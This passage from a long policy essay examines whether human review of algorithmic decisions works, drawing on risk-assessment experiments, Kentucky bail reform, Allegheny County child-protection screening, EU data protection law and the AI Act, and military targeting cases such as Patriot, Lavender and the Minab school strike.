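In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting the tool on 1,156 people. Some participants found the tool's estimate already filled in as the default answer, some saw which facts had raised or lowered it, and some learnt the true outcome after each case. Others made their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the tool's, and this method worked best. All the methods except feedback on outcomes made people reliably more accurate than having no tool, but none led people to rely on the tool more when it was performing better.

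A third experiment looked at decisions as well as predictions, because a judge who has estimated a defendant's risk must still weigh it against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 people to predict risk and then make a decision, and measured how likely they were to jail a defendant at each level of risk they perceived. The tool changed how people weighed risk as well as how they predicted it. Those shown its estimates reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a parallel test with government home-improvement loans, the tool made people more cautious at every level of risk and cut the aid they granted by 8.3%. A tool could therefore improve every official's predictions and still shift public policy in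 a way no legislature had chosen.

None of the participants in these experiments were judges. Green and Chen cite a study of simulated sentencing by 340 judges, in which a risk score made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a richer one. This suggests that professional experience does not prevent such effects, but it doesn't show how large they are in real courts.

### Judges in Kentucky

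In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision. The score ran from 0 to 24 points. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges received a recommendation not to demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Releases would have risen far more if judges had always followed the tool. It recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way reached only about 35% before falling again. The Intercept (2020), citing research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports an initial rise of 13 percentage points, more than half of which had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have increased releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, compared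 with an actual increase of 4 points. The 13-point rise is larger partly because it includes everyone released without posting bail, including some who could have paid and gone home anyway.

The Kentucky judges rejected most of the advice to be lenient, so they did not show automation bias. Green cites similar findings from other US courts. These overrides show that judges departed from a policy, but they were not necessarily mistakes, because some judges may have known something about a defendant that the score left out.

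*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines what influenced judges' bail decisions under the Kentucky reform. Judges had already been seeing risk scores before June 2011, when the reform added a recommendation only for cases below the high-risk line. Albright compared how decisions changed on either side of that line. Bail decisions without a money demand rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, or by about 50% for those just below the line, although the reform gave judges no new information about anyone's risk.

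Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges, because those who followed it could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Green worries that oversight rules shift blame onto front-line staff, but in Kentucky shifting some of it from judges to the legislature seems to have made judges more lenient. The study ends in 2013, so it does not show whether the effect outlasted the decline that Stevenson found. Black defendants also benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

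A court file may not show how much a risk score influenced the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that the judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. An auditor who counted such cases as agreement between judge and tool would overstate the tool's influence.

### A hotline with faulty scores

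The best evidence that officials can catch an algorithm's errors comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its hotlines receive about 15,000 calls a year reporting possible abuse or neglect, out of more than 4 million nationwide, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener decides whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave screeners a tool that searches administrative records and produces a score from 1 to 20.

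The tool uses two models. One estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance of another call about the same child. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

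The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen scores based on incomplete records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. A planned experiment of this kind would have been unethical because it would have given false scores to people deciding about children at risk.

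The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but their choice of calls changed. They investigated 71% of the calls whose recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was roughly the same whatever the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the visits to families supported these choices. Among investigated calls in the 11 to 15 range, the agency later provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

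Screeners had more difficulty with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels, but also up to 34% of the correct ones. Some rejections of correct labels may have been sensible, since screeners also consider matters such as recent investigations. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners recognised overestimates.

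The screeners had several advantages. They had heard the call or read its details, could look up the same records in a system that the fault had not affected, and had learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who started later would do as well. They are also unsure whether showing the facts behind each score would have helped. Screeners might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

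One limit of the study is that its "true" score is also a prediction, and it differs from the displayed score partly because information about a family changes as a case develops. Most displayed scores were also close to the recalculated ones. The main limit is that screeners could discover this fault because the correct data were available elsewhere. If a model systematically overestimates the risk for families who have often used public services, the records will contain no mistake to find. The county's experience is therefore good evidence that people can catch errors in the data, but weaker evidence that they can correct a biased model.

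### Outcomes that nobody sees

The formula for the residual error rate assumes that somebody can eventually find out the right answer. In a pretrial hearing that is possible only for defendants who are released. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them, or 20%, break the terms. Whether the judge was right to jail the other 300 depends on what they would have done:

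| Share of jailed defendants who would have broken the terms | Violations prevented | People jailed unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 240 |
| 60% | 180 | 120 |

The court's records would be identical in both scenarios, even though the judge in the first chooses whom to jail no better than a random draw would.

The gap also distorts any assessment of overrides. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool advised detaining, the court will learn whether that worked out, but if the judge jails a defendant whom the tool advised releasing, it never will. Overrides towards jail, the most common kind in Kentucky, are therefore the hardest to evaluate. Judges also have a reason to err in that direction, because their mistakes of leniency can end up in the newspapers while their mistakes of severity go unseen. Green and Chen's first two experiments avoid the problem by using only released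 defendants, but a judge had already considered these people safe enough to release, so accuracy on them may not carry over to defendants who were jailed.

Researchers can partly work around not knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the behavior of people whom only the lenient judges release gives some idea of how those jailed by the strict judges would have behaved. Researchers can also randomly choose which cases come with a score, then compare the total numbers of people jailed and rearrested in cases with and without one. This comparison doesn't require knowing what any particular prisoner would have done. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) develops a method of this kind and applies it to the Public Safety Assessment,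 a pretrial tool used in several US states.

Random assignment does not help if the recorded outcome is biased. An arrest depends on police activity as well as on the suspect's behaviour. If 20% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another crime, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate people from the first district as twice as dangerous. A judge who treated both groups alike would be right about crime but would look less accurate when measured against rearrests. Child-protection data have a similar weakness. One of Allegheny County's models predicts removal from home, which is a decision by the authorities and not a direct measure of harm to a child. Harm in a family that nobody investigates may never enter the records.

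Deciding how many people a court may jail to prevent one crime requires a value judgment, even with perfect data. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of being rearrested can reasonably disagree about release. An outside assessor can call one of them wrong only by assuming a particular balance between liberty and public safety. Performance-based regulation would therefore first need a political decision about that balance. For instance, a legislature could limit both the share of defendants held before trial and the share of released defendants who are rearrested. Kentucky's lawmakers took a step in this direction when they chose the level of risk below which judges should not require money bail.

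### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes institutional oversight as an alternative to human oversight policies. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in an important decision would first have to publish a written justification. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can mostly automate it. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

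To gather that evidence, the agency would test the algorithm first with members of the public, then with the officials who would use it. It would keep monitoring after introduction, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group. Green found no existing policy that required such tests of people and algorithm together before use.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council decides after discussing a published report at an open meeting.

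This is close to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe, but adds a public veto. It puts the burden of proof on the agency, so an untested human reviewer would no longer count as a safeguard. But the agency would be testing a tool it already wants, and laboratory cases with known outcomes have the same gaps as court records. Green's default also favours unaided officials, who would not have to pass any test. In Green and Chen's first experiment, unaided people made the least accurate predictions.

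More recent proposals focus on the reviewer's working conditions. In *Rethinking the Loop*, which covers public benefits in the United States, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) want overseers to have the power to change, suspend or shut down a system as well as correct single decisions. They call for dedicated staff with enough time and training to overturn the AI's decisions, and for benefit recipients to have a say from the planning stage onwards. Each agency would name the improvement it expects from oversight, such as less harmful or less biased decisions, and monitor whether it happens. They admit that little research exists on which methods work in benefits offices. They cite Green's paper to support their claim that oversight improves outcomes, but that paper argues that it usually does not.

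The social psychologist Spatola (2026) proposes more specific measurements in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. The paper reports experiments in which people who had got used to direct answers from an AI became less able to notice even its obvious errors. Agencies should therefore test whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a tool, and whether their workload leaves them time to look. Once the tool is in service, agencies should also keep monitoring for over-reliance and make sure that staff can use their right to override in practice.

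An agency could run the detection test on closed case files after deliberately corrupting some of the scores, which would recreate the Allegheny fault without endangering a child. Repeating the test every few months would show whether staff were missing a larger share of the errors. It would not reveal flaws in the model that the agency has failed to notice. To find those, somebody outside the agency would need access to the tool and its results. Of these three proposals, only Green's gives an outside body the power to refuse permission.

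## European data protection law and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known ban on "solely" automated decisions, the type of rule that Green considers weakest. It has applied since 2018 and determines when a person must take part in a decision. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further by listing what a human overseer must be able to do.

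### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

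Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions may not apply if someone reviews the case before the decision. If the organisation has lawfully automated the decision, the person affected can often demand a review afterwards.

European data protection authorities' joint guidelines state that a company cannot avoid Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Reviewers need the competence and authority to change the decision, and they must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch draft adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer cannot consider anything beyond what the algorithm used. This test concerns the reviewer's role rather than the results, so a bank could pass it with a conscientious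 reviewer who makes its lending decisions worse.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan, and gives the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

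In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, which software carried out. The score also affected people significantly, because the referring court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The GDPR therefore prohibits producing such a score unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided a valid exception.

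The CJEU wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. If the court had treated only the bank as having taken a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ the information required in Article 22 cases. The bank could not have supplied it either, because lenders generally do not know how an agency arrives at a score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign the refusal, because what matters is how strongly the score determines the outcome. A court can partly establish this from lending records. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, however, the scores may be accurate or its staff may have stopped checking, and the records, like an override rate, do not distinguish between the two. The difference did not affect OQ's rights, since she needed an explanation in either case, but it matters a great deal for the quality of lending. A lender that wanted to keep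 a score outside Article 22 could also approve a few low-scoring applicants, regardless of whether those approvals were sound.

The ruling also caused concern in the Netherlands, where finance ministers questioned whether the tax authority's profiling was lawful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies do not need a specific law to use software to select cases for closer examination, as long as a person then meaningfully assesses each one. Public bodies must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically.

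In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider reform, which the European Parliament tracks in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The new wording would have made clear that an organisation meeting the article's conditions may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The reform was still pending in spring 2026, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change. In July 2026 the EU adopted a separate law that amended the AI Act but not Article 22.

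### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, as well as AI safety components in infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells credit-scoring software would be a provider, and a bank that uses the software would be a deployer.

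Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must also cover misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The Act does not prescribe tests for these abilities, but the table lists some possible ones.

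| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect faults | Plant faults and count how many the overseers find |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Compare their decisions with and without wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask them what a given score means for a given case |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Check that overrides take effect and do not harm the overseer's career |
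| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Time an unannounced shutdown drill |

The second item is unusual because few laws mention automation bias by name, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias. Awareness may not help much, since Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias in breast screening among users who mistrusted the tool. Some causes are also beyond the provider's control, such as an employer giving each reviewer too many cases.

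The division of duties partly addresses this problem. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

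Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has an additional rule. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a single checker accepts 20% of false matches. If two checkers make their mistakes independently, both will accept only 4%. But if the second knows what the first concluded and repeats 60% of the first checker's mistakes, both will accept 12%.

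Requiring two confirmations also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, two independent checkers will together reject almost 10%. That may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest. However, the two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Performance duties in the same Act

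Other duties in the Act are closer to performance-based regulation (set out in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life so that the remaining risk is acceptable, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after the sale.

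None of these articles sets a maximum error rate. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds and has to justify them, as it would under management-based regulation.

The Act also does not expressly require anyone to test the AI and its overseer together. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, so the accuracy figure in the instructions describes the software alone. An accuracy of 98% would give e = 2% in the formula for the residual error rate but leave m and o unknown. A regulator could argue that the Act implies such a duty, because a provider that relies on human oversight to make a risk acceptable needs evidence that the oversight works. But the provider may never meet the overseers, and the deployer, which employs them, has no explicit duty to measure what they miss.

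Technical standards could settle the matter. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. If the standard on human oversight required tests with planted errors, most providers would probably run them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

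These delays are one reason why most high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed them only six days before that deadline. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification
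- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices

The European Parliament and Council also dropped the requirement that the Commission adopt a binding template for providers' plans to monitor systems after sale. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This will let providers adapt the plans to their own organisation but may make the results harder to compare. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify which duties it will relax for products whose own safety laws offer equal protection. These may include human oversight and accuracy.

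In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes to the AI Act are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But the delay also gives the standards bodies time to decide what evidence of effective oversight a provider should produce. Until December 2027, a rejected loan applicant will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

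### Assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) examines the assumptions behind such rules in its 2025 paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation. It rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's advice, it recommends that the deployer treat the system as if it were acting alone and organise the oversight accordingly. The EDPS also rejects the assumptions that explanations always help reviewers and that people and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses.

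Several of the EDPS's examples involve nominal reviewers who could not or would not intervene. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to demand repayments from people on benefits, staff were supposed to validate the debt notices, but many sent them without proper review because managers had set targets for the number of notices.

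Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could legally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

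Effective oversight also depends on the reviewer wanting the right result. The EU's Joint Research Centre studied how 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a system designed to reduce bias and some from one that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as safety.

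The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how people and systems work together. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS takes this as a reason to look more closely. Planted errors could help show whether the officers' trust was justified. Airport software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and produces an estimate of how much they miss.

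The EDPS is less enthusiastic about reviewing only a sample of decisions, because the reviewer usually sees them after they have taken effect and people outside the sample get no protection. This is a serious objection to replacing full review with sampling, but sampling is still one of the few practical ways to measure whether full review is working.

### Dutch guidance on reviewers

Guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens on "meaningful human intervention" lists questions that an organisation can ask about its own process. Many concern reviewers' working conditions, such as how many cases they must finish each day, which information they see first, and whether they can ask for more. As an example of how a reviewer can help, the guidance describes a fraud detector that marks a payment as suspicious because someone misplaced a comma, a typing error that a person would quickly recognise.

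The guidance recommends testing the algorithm together with its reviewers before introduction. Afterwards, the organisation can track how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, which the guidance describes only as a starting point for further investigation. It can also insert misleading data to see whether reviewers notice, give them some cases without the algorithm's advice, and mix randomly chosen people with those the algorithm has selected. The authority warns that monitoring may itself make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm, so organisations have to monitor them carefully.

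The Dutch authority published the final version in July 2025. That version also calls for continuous monitoring with measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The recommended tests come closer to measuring m and o than anything in the AI Act. But the guidance sets no threshold that reviewers must reach, and the consultation draft states that it is not a checklist.

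### Reasons for review that do not depend on error rates

Even a highly accurate system can leave people with a legitimate complaint. SCHUFA's method, as the CJEU describes it, groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a group will default on a loan, and the bank refuses all 100. The score may be exactly right about the group, but 80 of those refused would have repaid. One of them may have missed payments years ago because of an illness, and would reasonably want somebody at the bank to know that.

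Part of this argument is about accuracy, because extra information can lead to a better decision. Under the argument from dignity, people who may lose a home or a job deserve to have someone consider them as individuals, even if this doesn't change the result. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens links human discretion to dignity in this way. In its view, Article 22 implies a division of labour in which algorithms reflect general patterns and people attend to the circumstances of each case.

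The GDPR attaches more specific rights to this idea. People can give their point of view and contest the decision, but they can do neither properly without knowing the reasons. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports the Dutch authority's view that an explanation should let people check whether the data are accurate and lawfully processed, and then exercise their other rights. OQ could hardly dispute the weight SCHUFA gave to a fact if she did not know what it was. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions and of the main elements of those decisions.

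Someone must also be accountable for mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor wants people to be able to challenge public and private institutions in court, and warns against making the individual reviewer a scapegoat. This suggests that the institution should remain responsible whether or not an employee approved the decision. A named reviewer may help a court find out what happened, but people have the right to sue an institution such as a bank without one.

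These arguments do not justify every kind of human review. A clerk who has ten seconds per case and always accepts the system's output does not give anyone a hearing. People can also be biased, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that their reasoning is not always better or more transparent than an algorithm's. A right to be heard also does not usually require someone to approve every decision in advance, since most people who get a loan, for example, have no reason to want a hearing. A good appeal process could serve those who are refused, if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the outcome and waiting does not cause irreversible harm.

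A performance test could measure much of this. A regulator could set a maximum waiting time for appeals, check whether the reasons given match the factors that actually determined the decision, and test whether applicants understand the reasons. It would also need to re-examine a sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because appeals may reveal only a small share of the errors. Suppose that a bank wrongly refuses 500 applications, 100 of those applicants appeal, and the reviewers correct 80 of their cases. The process has corrected 80% of the wrongful refusals that were appealed, but only 16% of all wrongful refusals.

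Legislators who believe a machine should never decide certain questions about a person will still want a firm rule against it. For other decisions, a regulator could combine a limit on the average error rate with a guaranteed appeal. A low error rate protects applicants as a group, but someone whose application a bank wrongly refused still needs a way to have the decision corrected.

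## Military targeting

Many people who would accept an automated loan decision want a firm rule against letting a machine decide whom to kill. Governments have debated such a rule for more than a decade, mainly for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Meanwhile, armed forces have adopted software that proposes targets and leaves approval to an officer. Both kinds of system raise the question of which errors the person in charge can realistically catch.

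### Control and judgement

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, but no treaty defines it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that some states believe the laws of war already require such control, which implies that a person must constantly make analytical decisions. Others think how much a person must be involved depends on the context. For instance, a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a drone in a city.

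The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to relevant facts, such as the presence of civilians, and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for using it, so an operator who presses a button without that understanding does not meet this condition.

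Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012 and was substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials say the level varies with the weapon and the situation. A fully autonomous weapon can comply, because nobody has to approve each shot if a commander has made an informed decision about where, when and why to use the weapon.

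The directive pairs this loose standard with testing requirements. Developers must show in realistic trials that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. If the software changes, including through machine learning, developers must test it again. Operators need adequate training and displays they can understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so the Pentagon itself decides what performance is acceptable.

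The 2023 directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in published extracts from its contract with the Pentagon. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, which independently oversees trials of major weapons, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. The directive covers only weapons, so its testing requirements largely do not apply to planning software that recommends targets to a person.

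### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries with soldiers at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several failures. Patriot's software misclassified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types found worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery did not receive the aircraft's identification signal, probably because the aircraft had a power failure. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not check the track against the wider air picture. They had about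 a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on recognising false alarms.

The software made the first error, but missing data and lack of time left the crew little chance of correcting it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that operators had been using a largely automatic mode and that the army had trained them to trust it. That mode suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

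An error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its targets were friendly. The error rate was about one in 20,000 sorties, and around one in a million observations or lower. A test report that gave only the last figure would make the system look very safe.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, warned that a soldier at the controls does not have meaningful control without the expertise to recognise when the automation is wrong.

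### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

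The outlets also reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right in 90% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would remove any women among them but hardly any of the men, so the error rate would be nearly as high after the check as before it. The 90% figure also depends on a contested definition of who counts as a militant. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers or relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of militants.

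The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, lists Lavender among systems that generate target recommendations. Her description is closer to the outlets' account, but she offers no new evidence. The military and the outlets agree that a person was involved before each strike but disagree about how much that person checked.

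If the officers' account is accurate, the main failure was in policy, because commanders knew about the 10% error rate and still accepted a review too short to reduce it. The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Perfect identification would not have prevented those deaths, so a safety assessment would have to measure civilian harm as well as accuracy.

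### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that the old watchtowers were gone and the site had a sports field and blue and pink walls.

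The United States used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, in its campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven merged radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture and suggested which unit should strike a target and how. Anthropic's language model Claude scanned and summarised documents within the system. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

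The Pentagon had not released its findings on the school attack by 26 November, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The United Nations considers the attack a war crime and points to outdated target data, according to heise online's *UN* (2026).

Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials speaking anonymously to reporters. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the school as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which ran the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official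 target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

Three sources told CNN that the military's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

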